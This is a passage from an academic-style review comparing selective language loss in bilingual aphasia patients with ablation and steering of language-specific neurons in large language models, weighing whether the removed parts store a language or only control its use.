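Ablation solves this problem because an experimenter can disable a model's French neurons, restore them and then disable its Arabic ones, so both results come from the same network. A double dissociation in one model is therefore better evidence than one in any pair of patients. CRANE's English and Vietnamese neuron sets don't show a double dissociation, because removing either harmed Vietnamese more than English. With the September 2026 method, most ablations greatly worsened prediction in one language and barely affected the others, which makes it very unlikely that the languages merely need different amounts of one shared resource.

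Anyone who generalizes from one model to another makes the assumption again. Malharin and colleagues found that the effects of damage varied little across their ten trained networks, but those networks differed only in their random starting weights. Commercial models also differ in design and training text, and their "Chinese neurons" can do different things.

### Separateness that researchers can read but not remove

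Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, investigated when a model acquires neurons whose removal damages one domain and spares others. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and separately compared four groups of academic subjects: quantitative, biomedical, elementary science, and the humanities and social sciences. They used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

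Their measure was the share of a neuron's activity that belongs to each domain. If $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of neuron $n$'s activation on text from domain $d$, the share is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

A neuron with no preference among four domains has a share of 0.25 in each. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60 for one of the languages or code. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 0.60 for an academic subject.

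Armstrong and colleagues then set to zero the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each domain, and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size. Removing the neurons for a language or for code multiplied perplexity in that domain by 6 to 29 on average, depending on the model. Average perplexity in the other domains changed by about 6% or less. The most extreme result was in Mistral-7B, where removing the Chinese neurons made Chinese perplexity about 5,300 times as high as after the random ablation, but English perplexity only about 1% higher.

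Removing a subject's neurons had a much less selective effect. It lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points in that subject and by 3 to 8 points in the others. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat, which is too strong, since accuracy fell more in the target subject. They also measured subjects by exam accuracy, which can't fall much below guessing, and languages by prediction error, which can rise indefinitely. The contrast between subjects and languages is therefore smaller than it looks from the raw figures, but it probably doesn't disappear, because the difference in neurons' activity doesn't depend on either measure.

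Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training text. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese adjusts some weights that English hardly uses. Questions about biology and physics share most of their words and grammar, so they adjust much the same weights. This explanation fits Tang and colleagues' finding that removing Spanish neurons also damaged French. But Armstrong and colleagues examined only finished models. Testing the explanation would require training models on texts that differ in how many tokens they share, then checking whether separable neurons appear.

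Even the neurons for code were not exclusive to code. Removing them lowered the three models' scores on English mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points, again compared with a random ablation. Crossed deficits show only that the tested domains can fail separately, and an untested ability may depend on the same neurons. Removing the English neurons made almost no difference to the mathematics scores of two models. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the score by 10 points in Llama-3.2-3B but hardly changed it in the other two models. The test had only 150 problems, so the 10-point drop is uncertain, but if it is real, neurons chosen in the same way have different roles in different models.

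Although no neurons were specific to one subject, a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. The activations evidently contain information that distinguishes biology from history, but it is spread across neurons involved in both. Being able to read a distinction from a network or a brain scan is therefore not evidence that anyone could remove one side of it without the other.

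Failing to disable one language without the other doesn't prove that there is only one system. Another method might find language-specific neurons that average activity doesn't reveal. Coltheart also raises the possibility that separate mental processes are spread over the same tissue, so that almost any lesion would damage them all. If a network were organized this way, disabling whole neurons would almost never produce a double dissociation, however distinct the processes were.

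## Selective loss as a failure of language control

A patient who can no longer speak one of two languages might still know it, even if the two languages depended on wholly separate tissue. The third premise of the localization claim, that failure means loss, rules this out. The clearest human evidence against the premise comes from patients whose ability to speak alternated between their languages.

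### Languages that took turns

A.D., the nun whose two languages alternated from day to day, was 48 and fluent in French and Arabic when she injured the left side of her brain in a moped accident in Morocco. For a while she could not speak at all. Then she managed a few words of Arabic. The alternation began after she had flown to a hospital in France. Paradis, Goldblum and Abidi published her case in 1982, with a second one. The table follows the summary by Sajid and colleagues, which labels the languages only as L1 and L2. The table starts on the day after a period in which L1 was her better language.

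| Day | Better language for naming and speaking | Translating L1 into L2 | Translating L2 into L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L2 | no result given | no result given |
| 2 | L1 | good | bad |
| 3 | L2 | poor | excellent |
| 4 | L1 good, L2 not given | no result given | no result given |
| 11 | L2 | very poor | very poor |
| 24 | L2, or equal | poor | poor |
| 25 | L2, or equal | good | poor |

On day 2, A.D. could name pictures in L1 but not in L2, yet she translated easily into L2 and hardly at all into L1. She could produce L2 words when she heard their L1 equivalents, but not when she saw pictures. On day 3, both results reversed. This pattern is called paradoxical translation.

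The paradox is clear only on those two days. On days 11 and 24 she translated badly in both directions, and on day 25 she translated better into the language she spoke at least as well as the other, which is not paradoxical. The second patient's languages swapped over weeks instead of days. In the third week, when the patient's L2 was at least as good as L1, translation into L1 was excellent and translation into L2 was very poor. A week later, both languages and both directions of translation were fine.

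Brain damage can't have erased a language that came back the next day, because A.D. could not have relearned Arabic overnight. She also understood both languages well and could repeat words in both. Her translations on day 2 are even better evidence, since they show that she could retrieve L2 words on the same day that she could not name pictures in L2. This double dissociation between naming and translating occurred within one person, so the argument doesn't have to assume that two patients' brains were alike before the damage.

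Paradis goes further and concludes that alternation "could definitely not be accounted for by differential localization". He argues that if damage had destroyed the site for Arabic by Monday, the patient could not have spoken Arabic on Tuesday. This rules out a destroyed site, but two separate sites could still each stop working for a day and then recover. A.D.'s case is therefore a counterexample to the third premise but has no bearing on the second.

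### From thresholds to suppression

Pitres, whose rule favoured the most familiar language, had already suggested in 1895 that a missing language might be inhibited rather than destroyed. Paradis developed this idea into the activation threshold hypothesis, in which a word becomes available when the impulses reaching it meet its threshold. Each use lowers the threshold, which then slowly rises until the next use. Someone who can generate 8 units of input for the French word *chien* can say it while its threshold is 6. If damage raises the threshold to 10, they can no longer say it, although the brain still stores it.

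Understanding a word takes fewer impulses than saying it, partly because the sound of the word supplies some of them. A patient with raised thresholds for one language might therefore understand it without being able to speak it. *Stroke or No Stroke* (Gray, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) describes a man who arrived at an emergency department in roughly this state. He understood English but could not express himself in it, and he still spoke fluent French.

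Thresholds alone don't explain A.D.'s translations. If her L2 thresholds were too high for naming on day 2, they should also have been too high for translating into L2. Translating into L1, with its low thresholds, should have been easy.

David Green's account, first published in 1986, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of suppression. To name a picture of a dog in L1, a bilingual has to avoid saying the L2 word instead. Green calls this external suppression of L2. To translate a heard L2 word into L1, she has to stop herself from repeating it, which Green calls internal suppression of L2. Each kind draws on its own limited resource, which runs down with use and then regenerates.

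On this account, A.D. could suppress L2 externally on day 2, so she named pictures in L1. This depleted the resource for suppressing L2, and on day 3 she could no longer suppress it. Meanwhile, the resource for suppressing L1 had regenerated, so she could now name pictures in L2. The account explains her translation in the same way, but with internal suppression. Translating from L1 into L2 on day 2 depleted her ability to suppress the L1 word she had just heard, so on day 3 she translated poorly in that direction, though excellently from L2 into L1.

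Green's account is ingenious, but it fits the data a little too easily. It has two kinds of suppression for each of two languages, and each of these four resources can be sufficient or insufficient on a given day. The 16 resulting combinations are enough to match every possible set of passes and failures on two naming tests and two translation tests. The claim about depletion is easier to test. If Green is right, a patient like A.D. who spends all morning naming pictures in one language should lose it sooner, whereas Paradis's hypothesis suggests that practice should make the language easier to access. Both could be true over different periods, but a patient's record can't show this if nobody measured how much the patient practiced.

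### The control network and the patterns of recovery

Green and Abutalebi (2008), in *Understanding the link between bilingual aphasia and language control*, argue that both languages share one network and that separate circuits select which language the speaker uses. The main circuit is a loop through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, the thalamus, and the caudate and globus pallidus, which are part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. When healthy bilinguals switch languages, activity rises in the prefrontal cortex and the head of the caudate. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, detects that two responses are competing and signals the prefrontal cortex, which suppresses the unwanted one.

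Damage to these circuits could produce every pattern in Paradis's classification. Most of the entries below come from Green and Abutalebi, who build on Paradis, and the entry for successive recovery extends their reasoning.

| Pattern | State of language control |
|---|---|
| Parallel | Both languages are equally inhibited |
| Differential | One language is more inhibited than the other |
| Selective | The threshold of one language stays too high |
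| Successive | Inhibition of one language lifts later |
| Antagonistic | Inhibition moves from one language to the other |
| Blended | The patient can no longer inhibit either language selectively |

Green and Abutalebi also expect parallel recovery when control is intact, because damage to a shared network should affect both languages. Parallel recovery, the most common pattern in the published reviews, is therefore not evidence for or against impaired control. A theory that can explain any recovery pattern by adjusting the amounts of inhibition it assumes needs a measure of control that is independent of the pattern.

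### When control fails and both languages survive

S.J.'s case shows that language control can fail on its own. He kept switching into Friulian with people who spoke only Italian, and he also switched into Italian when asked to speak only Friulian, yet he understood both languages normally. His lesion included the left prefrontal cortex and part of the anterior cingulate, where Green and Abutalebi would expect damage to cause this kind of problem. The case supports the distinction between knowing a language and controlling it, but because S.J. had not lost a language, it does not show that patients who do lose one have a control problem.

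A.H., who spoke Armenian, English and Italian, fits the blended pattern better than S.J. because she mixed languages within a sentence, as in "I cannot communicare con you." Her lesion was in the white matter around the left caudate.

The most informative case is a ten-year-old boy with English as his L1 and Dutch as his L2, whom Peter Mariën and colleagues followed for months. After a bleed in the left thalamus, his English recovered but his Dutch did not, despite therapy in Dutch. Five months later he had another bleed, became aphasic in both languages and began to switch between them uncontrollably. The switching stopped as blood flow improved in the left frontal lobe and caudate. Green and Abutalebi take this as support for the control network, which convincingly explains the switching. However, the boy remained aphasic in both languages after the switching stopped, and blood flow stayed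 low in the temporo-parietal areas and the thalamus. The problem that caused the switching therefore does not explain why both languages stayed impaired.

Surgeons have also triggered a switch directly. Martín-Fernández and colleagues describe a French speaker with moderate Chinese who changed from French to Chinese when a surgeon stimulated a spot in his left frontal lobe. He switched without hesitation and the effect was reversible, which suggests that the current disturbed his choice of language rather than his French.

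Some apparent failures of control may be sensible decisions. A patient who can't find a word in Spanish may say it in English because the examiner knows English. In *Pathological Language-Switching/Mixing and Its Relationship to Domain-General Cognitive Control*, Fyndanis and Lehtonen (2022) therefore checked whether patients switched even into a language the listener didn't understand. Of the 11 studies they reviewed, five clearly reported such switching, including those of S.J., A.H. and the boy. One possibly did, and five probably did not. Poor control is also not universal in bilingual aphasia. In *Voluntary Language Switching in the Context of Bilingual Aphasia*, patients with mild to moderate aphasia switched as often as healthy people when free to choose their language.

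If language control were part of executive control, which people also use in nonverbal tasks, researchers could use those tasks to measure it independently. *Executive and Language Control in the Multilingual Brain* (Kong, Abutalebi and colleagues, 2014) reports a patient with both kinds of control impaired. But according to Fyndanis and Lehtonen, that patient's language switching probably didn't stop listeners from understanding. They list no definite deficit in nonverbal control among the five clear cases, although some of these patients took few relevant tests. *The Cognitive Neurology of Bilingualism in the Age of Globalization* (Abutalebi and Weekes, 2014) reports that another group, in the same journal issue as Kong's study, concluded that language control and executive control are independent but interact. A normal score on a general test of executive control therefore can't rule out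 a failure of language control.

### Losing the mother tongue

*Paradoxical selective recovery in a bilingual aphasic following subcortical lesion* (Aglioti and Fabbro, 1993) describes a woman whose stroke had mainly damaged the left basal ganglia and spared the cortex. She had severe trouble producing her mother tongue but did much better in a second language that she had hardly spoken. *Neurolinguistic and follow-up study of an unusual pattern of recovery* (Aglioti, Beltramello and colleagues, 1996) identifies her as E.M. and the languages as Venetian and standard Italian.

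Green and Abutalebi suggest that E.M. may have become stuck in Italian because she could no longer select Venetian. That is possible, but her languages did not alternate, as A.D.'s did, so erasure can't be ruled out the same way. The gap between her languages stayed the same for more than a year, and she did worse in Venetian both when translating and when speaking freely. She also scored normally on a card-sorting test that requires people to change rules, though she took it a year after her stroke, when an early control deficit might have passed.

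The neuroscientist Michael Ullman offers a different explanation, in which E.M. could have lost knowledge of the language itself, not just control over it. People store facts in declarative memory and skills in procedural memory. Amnesic patients who can't remember a new address can still learn a new skill, so the two systems can fail separately. Ullman proposes that words belong to declarative memory, which depends on temporal and parietal areas, while the grammar of a first language belongs to procedural memory, which depends on the frontal lobes and basal ganglia. Someone who learns a second language late may at first store its grammar in declarative memory too, then rely more on procedural memory as they become proficient. Damage to the basal ganglia should therefore harm the grammar of the first language most.

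This is close to Paradis's suggestion that some patients get by on rules they learned at school, and to Aglioti and Fabbro's conclusion from their case that the left basal ganglia help to produce a highly automatic language. E.M.'s errors provide some support for Ullman's version. She had about as much trouble finding words in Italian as in Venetian, but tended to make more grammatical errors in Venetian, such as leaving out function words. Green and Abutalebi reply that these differences were small, and that her overwhelming symptom was speaking Italian instead of Venetian.

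Ullman's other main case is a 16-year-old Chinese speaker who had lived in the United States for six years. After an infection damaged his left temporal lobe, he could not speak or understand English for three weeks, but he named things normally in Mandarin. Green and Abutalebi point out that he had been fairly proficient in English, so by Ullman's theory his English grammar should have depended largely on the undamaged procedural system. His Mandarin grammar had also become simpler. Green and Abutalebi suspect instead that his thresholds for English words had risen, although his loss of comprehension makes him a less obvious example of blocked access than A.D.

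The same dispute arises over a 91-year-old speaker of Galician and Spanish. *Paradoxical recovery in a bilingual patient with aphasia after right capsuloputaminal infarction* (García-Caballero et al., 2007) reports that after a stroke deep in the right hemisphere, she spoke fluent Spanish but not Galician, her mother tongue. She had never learned to read or write Galician because the Franco regime had banned schooling in it, and García-Caballero's group suggested that she had therefore stored it more implicitly than Spanish. But she had read and watched television in Spanish for years, and Ullman's theory predicts damage to both languages at that level of proficiency. When asked to repeat Galician words, she sometimes translated them into Spanish, so she must still have recognized them. A year later she could name objects in Galician, though she still hardly spoke it spontaneously.

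Evidence from two Spanish-Catalan patients, cited by Green and Abutalebi, also counts against the division of grammar that Ullman's explanation requires. Both patients spoke ungrammatically but did better on regular verbs than on irregular ones in both languages. If frontal and basal ganglia circuits apply grammatical rules, damage to them should harm regular verbs more, because people must memorize irregular forms. However, regular verbs may have been protected because their patterns are more common. Even if Ullman is right, his theory explains the loss of a language's grammar much better than the loss of its words, so it can't account for the loss of a whole language.

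### Measuring and simulating control

In *The Role of the Cognitive Control System in Recovery from Bilingual Aphasia*, Radman, Mouthon and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of language control in the brain as patients recovered their languages. They scanned five late bilinguals naming pictures in each language, about a month after the brain damage and again three months later. They used the scans to estimate how strongly activity in one region influenced activity in another, for 15 connections among five language and control regions.

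Three patients improved in both languages, and at the second scan roughly as many of their connections were stronger in L1 as in L2. One patient improved only in French, and the number of connections stronger in French rose from 7 to 10. Another, whose French was already good at the first test, improved only in English, and the number stronger in English rose from 7 to 12. Across these two patients, the language that improved had the stronger connection in 14 of 30 comparisons at the first scan and 22 of 30 at the second ($p = 0.035$).

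That test wrongly treats 30 connections in two brains as independent observations. Radman and colleagues also correlated changes in language scores with changes in particular connections across all five patients. One correlation was −0.90, with a reported $p$ of 0.037. But two sets of five untied ranks can be paired in only 120 ways, and 10 of these give a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction, so the exact probability is 10/120, or 0.083.

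The behavioural results fit poorly with the control account. Only two patients improved significantly on switching tasks, and the other three recovered language without significant improvement on those tasks. The stronger connections might also be a result of recovery, since a patient who speaks more French will use the circuits for French more.

Sajid and colleagues built an artificial agent and impaired its language control without deleting any of its words. The agent named pictures, repeated words and translated words for 12 concepts in two languages, and on each trial it had to infer which language to answer in. To impair it, they lowered its sensory precision, their term for its confidence about what had caused the things it heard and saw, for one language at a time. They ran 30 trials on each of nine simulated days.

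An undamaged agent made no errors. When precision was low for L1, the agent named pictures in L2 instead of L1. When asked to translate an L1 word into L2, it failed to infer that the answer belonged in L2 and repeated the word in L1. It could still repeat words and translate from L2 into L1. A single fault produced both the naming failure and the paradoxical translation, which is a simpler explanation than Green's four resources.

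Sajid and colleagues produced the alternation themselves, by switching the reduced precision from one language to the other. They link precision to acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts attention in the brain, but the simulation does not include acetylcholine, and they did not fit it to any patient's individual answers. They accept that other changes to the model might work equally well. The simulation shows that an agent can have A.D.'s main symptoms with its vocabulary intact, but not that A.D. had the same fault as the agent. Her errors would be one clue, because the agent fails by answering in the wrong language rather than by falling silent.

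### Telling lost knowledge from blocked access

A.D.'s languages swapped so quickly that both had clearly survived, even without a special test. For less obvious cases, Warrington and Shallice developed criteria from 1979 onwards for judging whether knowledge had survived, working with patients who had trouble with the meanings of individual words.

| Observation | If storage is lost | If access is blocked |
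|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test in another session | The patient fails on the same words | The patient fails on different words |
| Giving a cue | Little help | The word often becomes available |
| Comparing common and rare words | Common words survive much better | Frequency matters less |
| Allowing more time between items | No effect | Performance improves |

Suppose a patient names 60 of 100 pictures on Monday and 60 again on Tuesday. If the other 40 words are gone, she will miss the same 40 both times. If every word is intact but each attempt has a 40% chance of failing, she should name only about 36 of the pictures on both days.

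Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 1993 that these predictions don't follow without an explicit theory of how the brain stores and retrieves words. For example, damage might leave every stored word so degraded that it works 60% of the time, and the patient would again name 36 pictures on each day. Or damage might permanently block the route to 40 particular words, and she would fail on the same 40 even though none had been erased. Rapp and Caramazza also argued that patients did not reliably show the four signs together.

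Under Paradis's hypothesis, common words have lower thresholds because people use them more. Raised thresholds should therefore block rare words and leave common ones available, even though all the words are still stored. A clinician applying the frequency criterion would diagnose lost storage in exactly the patients whom Paradis considers to have blocked access. Green's theory fits the timing criterion better, because a resource that runs down with use should recover with rest.

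The criteria are better for establishing that a word survives than that it is lost. If a patient produces a word today that she could not produce yesterday, and has had no chance to relearn it, the word was still there. If she fails every time, with every cue, the word may be gone, or she may never have received the cue that works. This makes Green and Abutalebi's explanation of selective recovery, a permanently raised threshold, hard to refute. For the same reason, E.M.'s stable deficit doesn't establish that she had lost her Venetian.

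### Observations that would separate the accounts

Ullman's explanation and Green and Abutalebi's both involve damage to circuits through the basal ganglia, so the site of the lesion can't show which is right in E.M.'s case, but her pattern of errors could. If she has lost procedural knowledge of Venetian, she should make grammatical errors whenever she manages to speak it and have trouble judging whether a Venetian sentence is correctly formed. If she can't select Venetian, she should judge such sentences normally, and Italian words should intrude when she tries to speak it.

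Clinicians could also vary the competition between the languages. A patient with a control problem should find it easier to keep Italian out after several days of hearing and speaking only Venetian, and harder in a session that mixes both languages. A patient who has lost her Venetian grammar would benefit less from those days, at least before she has had time to relearn anything. Comparing patients with different levels of L2 proficiency would help too. Ullman's theory predicts that basal ganglia damage will spare L2 grammar mainly in people who spoke L2 poorly, whereas a failure to select L1 could leave even a highly proficient L2 intact.

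The woman in *Bilingual Aphasia and subcortical-cortical lesions* already provides a version of this test. Her mother tongue suffered after a stroke in the caudate and improved when the damage spread to the cortex, while her second language deteriorated. The study's explanation, which resembles Ullman's, is that the mother tongue relies on implicit memory beneath the cortex and the second language on explicit memory within it. This explains why each lesion harmed the language it did, but not why the mother tongue improved, since further damage can't restore knowledge that an earlier stroke destroyed. If her second language had been suppressing a mother tongue that survived the first stroke, weakening the second language would have lifted the suppression. The improvement might instead have been ordinary recovery that coincided with the new damage, but even then the first stroke is unlikely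 to have erased her mother tongue.

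## Whether the removed parts held a language or steered its use

A language model that stops writing Chinese after an ablation may have lost its knowledge of Chinese, or only the neurons that steered it towards using the language. Either way, it gives fewer good answers in Chinese.

### A shared middle between language-specific ends

The removed parts could plausibly have steered the use of a language, because models seem to do much of their processing in a form common to many languages. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues examined the middle layers of Llama-2 with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after a given layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wendler's team found these layers predicted English words before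 words of the target language. This suggested that models translate a question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. But the logit lens can express a state only as words, so a concept that belongs to no language would look English if the nearest word happened to be English.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They approximated the model's feed-forward blocks with a second network, whose units, called features, mostly respond to something recognizable. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages.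 Replacing the early features that detect the text's language changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

The researchers still describe English as the model's default output. The shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word, while the words in other languages depended more on features specific to those languages.

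Languages can share features in the middle layers without English, however. Harrasse and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages. Features were most language-specific in the early and late layers and most widely shared in the middle, whether English made up 90% of the training text or 20%. A model trained only on the other four languages showed the same pattern.

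Language-specific neurons in recent models are mostly in the late layers. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. If languages share the middle layers, a model without its late French neurons should still read a question in French and work out the answer, but give it in another language, usually English. Removing early French neurons should instead make the question harder to read.

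Besides selecting a language, late neurons may store the information needed to turn concepts into words, such as the concept of a dog into *chien*. A model that lost this information for French could still understand French and answer in English, as could a model that had only stopped selecting French. An English answer to a French question therefore shows that the model can still understand French, but not that it can still produce it.

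### Making a model switch languages

Gurgurov and colleagues tested steering directly in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They identified neurons for each language with LAPE, which selects those active mainly in a few languages. They then translated six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", into 21 languages. While a model answered, they set the neurons for the question's language to zero or slightly below and raised each neuron for another language by its average activation in that language.

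In Llama-3.1-8B, adding activity to the chosen language's neurons and disabling the original language's neurons produced an answer in the chosen language 55% of the time. Adding activity without disabling the original language's neurons worked 43% of the time. Fixing the chosen language's neurons at their average values, instead of adding to them, worked less often, 43% of the time with the original language's neurons disabled and 33% without.

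Some of the answers also made sense. When asked in German how it was, the model replied in Japanese that it was fine today. It had evidently understood the German with its German neurons disabled, which is evidence for steering. But the 55% figure measures only whether the answers were in the right language, and answering a few questions about names and colours takes little knowledge of any language. Forcing also worked less well for languages that probably had less training text, as one would expect if these neurons can select a language but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

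In a separate test with 70 English questions, Gurgurov and colleagues disabled the neurons for one major language after another. Without its English neurons, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons also disabled, it answered mostly in Russian. Some English answers persisted throughout. A model that had lost its English should have had trouble understanding the questions as well as answering in English, but the test recorded only the language of the answers.

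The neuron counts also fit steering better than storage. At the strictest threshold, LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English and 1,492 to Tibetan, although Llama-3.1 was trained on far more English. If these neurons stored the languages, English should have more of them than Tibetan. The low English count fits steering because the model needs little steering toward its default language. However, LAPE misses English neurons whose average activation is negative, which weakens this argument.

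Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ablated a direction in the residual stream instead of a set of neurons. At each layer, he found a direction $d$ that separated Chinese from English text, then removed a state's position along it:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

$h$ is the residual stream, $\mu$ is its average over both languages, and $d$ is a vector of length one. The edit leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. When Srivastav applied it at the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model from 2026, the share of Chinese characters in the output fell from 89% to 18%. Applying it in early or middle layers changed little. He interprets the result as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs the direction $d$ to represent Chinese.

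He also pushed the model along the direction from English towards Chinese while it answered 200 science questions. A moderate push made it reason in Chinese on 98% of them, and its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the drop came from answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, although those questions may have been easier. The model's knowledge of science was therefore largely available in either language. A stronger push produced Chinese every time but never a valid answer, so a large enough push can damage much more than the choice of language.

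### Answering in the wrong language by mistake

Models also switch languages without any intervention, a fault that researchers call language confusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures how often every line of a response is in the right language. Cohere's Command R passed 99% of the time when the question and the required answer were in the same language, but only 74% when the languages differed.

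Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-8B, which often answered in English when it should have used another language. In its middle layers, English words ranked highest in the predictions for both correct and confused answers. Words of the right language overtook English in the last few layers when the model answered correctly, but not when it became confused.

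The researchers then compared the model with a version that had been further trained on multilingual instructions and rarely made this mistake. For each language, they identified the 100 neurons whose contribution to the errors had fallen most after that training, and set them to zero in the original model. The average share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78% across 14 languages, and from 16% to 83% for Hindi.

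This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can contain a language it doesn't use. Zeroing 100 neurons can't have added Hindi to Llama3-8B, just as A.D. can't have relearned Arabic overnight. The model must already have been able to write Hindi, and those neurons must have helped keep it from doing so. The result shows that failure to produce a language is poor evidence of its absence, though it doesn't show that every ablation that stops a model from using a language works by steering.

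The edit had few side effects. Accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. The drop is small, but guessing among the three options would score 33.3%, so the model lost about 11% of its above-chance accuracy.

Replacing a single token was often enough to keep Llama3-8B in the right language. At the point where the model first switched, Nie and colleagues substituted the token that the multilingual version would have produced, then let the original model continue. The share of responses entirely in the right language rose from 37% to 69%. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that, at points where Qwen3-8B was liable to switch, at least one of its three most probable tokens was consistent with the current language 99.3% of the time. A token in the right language isn't necessarily the right word, but both models clearly still had vocabulary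 in that language.

How often a model seems to confuse languages depends partly on the measure. *TLPO* (2026) accepts a word if all its characters belong to the target language's character set. This test catches Chinese characters in a Russian answer but can miss an English word in a French one.

### Comprehension without the language's neurons

To separate steering from knowledge, experimenters need tasks in which the model must understand a language without writing it. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) used XNLI, where the answer is only a label, and XQuAD, where the model must give an exact phrase from a passage. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on the English version of each task, then tested them in other languages. The table shows their results for the two languages they tested on both tasks, with each language's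 LAPE neurons set to zero.

| Model and language | XNLI accuracy, before → after | XQuAD exact answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5% → 79.8% | 41% → 32% |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0% → 74.4% | 38% → 23% |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5% → 79.2% | 39% → 13% |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1% → 74.9% | 38% → 22% |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the neurons did little harm to task performance, even though it made the models much worse at predicting text. The conclusion about task performance holds for XNLI, where the models lost at most 3% of their above-chance performance in these four cases, but not for XQuAD. This difference fits the idea that the neurons steer which language the model uses, because a correct XQuAD answer given in English would get no credit. But finding an exact phrase may also take more knowledge of Hindi than choosing among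 three labels. Checking the language of the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

Zeroing neurons that Mondal and colleagues selected by a different method barely affected either task. Either explanation therefore applies only to a set of neurons chosen in a particular way, not to "the Hindi neurons" in general.

The researchers mainly wanted to improve performance in languages with little training text. They raised the activity of the target language's neurons, trained only those neurons further, or did both. Raising activity improved XNLI accuracy by less than one percentage point at best, and often reduced it. Training the Urdu neurons of Llama 3.1 left Urdu accuracy at 69.8%, compared with 70.0% without this training. Training randomly chosen neurons worked about as well.

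The experiment can't rule out that the neurons store Urdu, because the training examples were in English and contained no Urdu to learn. The lack of improvement is better evidence against a simple form of steering, in which the model can already do the task in Urdu and only needs a stronger push towards the language.

Gurgurov and colleagues found gains from adding activity, including up to 10% in translation. They attribute the difference from Mondal's results partly to their gentler method and partly to testing models that had not trained on the tasks. Such models can fail in more ways, including by translating into the wrong language, and steering alone could fix that last error.

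The best evidence of lost comprehension comes from the September 2026 experiments on Belebele, in which Llama-3.1-8B lost 22% of its above-chance performance in the target language. A change in output language can't easily explain that loss, because the model only had to choose among four answers. The removed neurons may hold some knowledge of the language, or help convert its text into the form that the shared layers use. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move a model's internal state between language-specific and shared forms, and only some of them are specific to one language. Damage to such neurons could impair comprehension without erasing any words or grammar.

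### Why perplexity can't decide

Many ablation studies measure damage by perplexity, which combines the choice of language with knowledge of it. Suppose that on a Chinese text a model gives a total probability $s$ to Chinese tokens, and that $q$ is the correct token's share of this total. The probability of the correct token is $s \times q$. Over a whole text, this gives

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{within Chinese}}}{\bar s}$$

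where $\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{within Chinese}}$ is the perplexity calculated from $q$ alone and $\bar s$ is the geometric mean of $s$. If an ablation lowers $\bar s$ from 0.9 to 0.3, perplexity triples even though the model's choices among Chinese words are exactly as good as before. The tripling of perplexity in the September 2026 experiments could have arisen this way. It is harder to explain the 5,300-fold increase that Armstrong and colleagues found in Mistral-7B, because the model would have had to give Chinese tokens less than 0.02% of the probability in the middle of a Chinese text.

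Experimenters could report the two parts separately. This would be easy for Chinese and English, which use different characters, and harder for Spanish and Italian, which share many tokens.

Grammaticality judgements avoid most of the problem. The experimenter gives a model two sentences in the same language, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. A general bias against English lowers both probabilities by about the same factor, so it should hardly affect the comparison.

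In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used 67,000 such pairs to test small models trained on English and one of 15 other languages. For each kind of grammatical construction, they zeroed the 5% of units that best distinguished correct English sentences from incorrect ones. Accuracy fell by about 3%, compared with less than 1% when they zeroed random units. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the models lost more than 3% of their grammatical ability, but they kept most of it. The researchers chose these units for their response to grammar, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they zeroed neurons chosen for their response to English.

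Issam and colleagues also found that the surrounding text matters. When they put a translation before each English pair, German, French and Spanish translations tended to help the models choose correctly, while Japanese, Korean and Thai ones tended to mislead them. Ablations suggested that attention units carried this influence, so an experimenter who ablates only feed-forward neurons may miss it. Anyone comparing grammaticality before and after an ablation should also keep the language of the preceding text the same.

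### Knowledge of a culture

Knowing about Persian customs is different from knowing Persian, and a model could lose either. Namazifard and Galke tried to separate the two in four models by taking the neurons most specific to a culture and excluding any that LAPE had assigned to its language. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the remaining neurons raised perplexity about 76% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons, and had little effect on text from other cultures.

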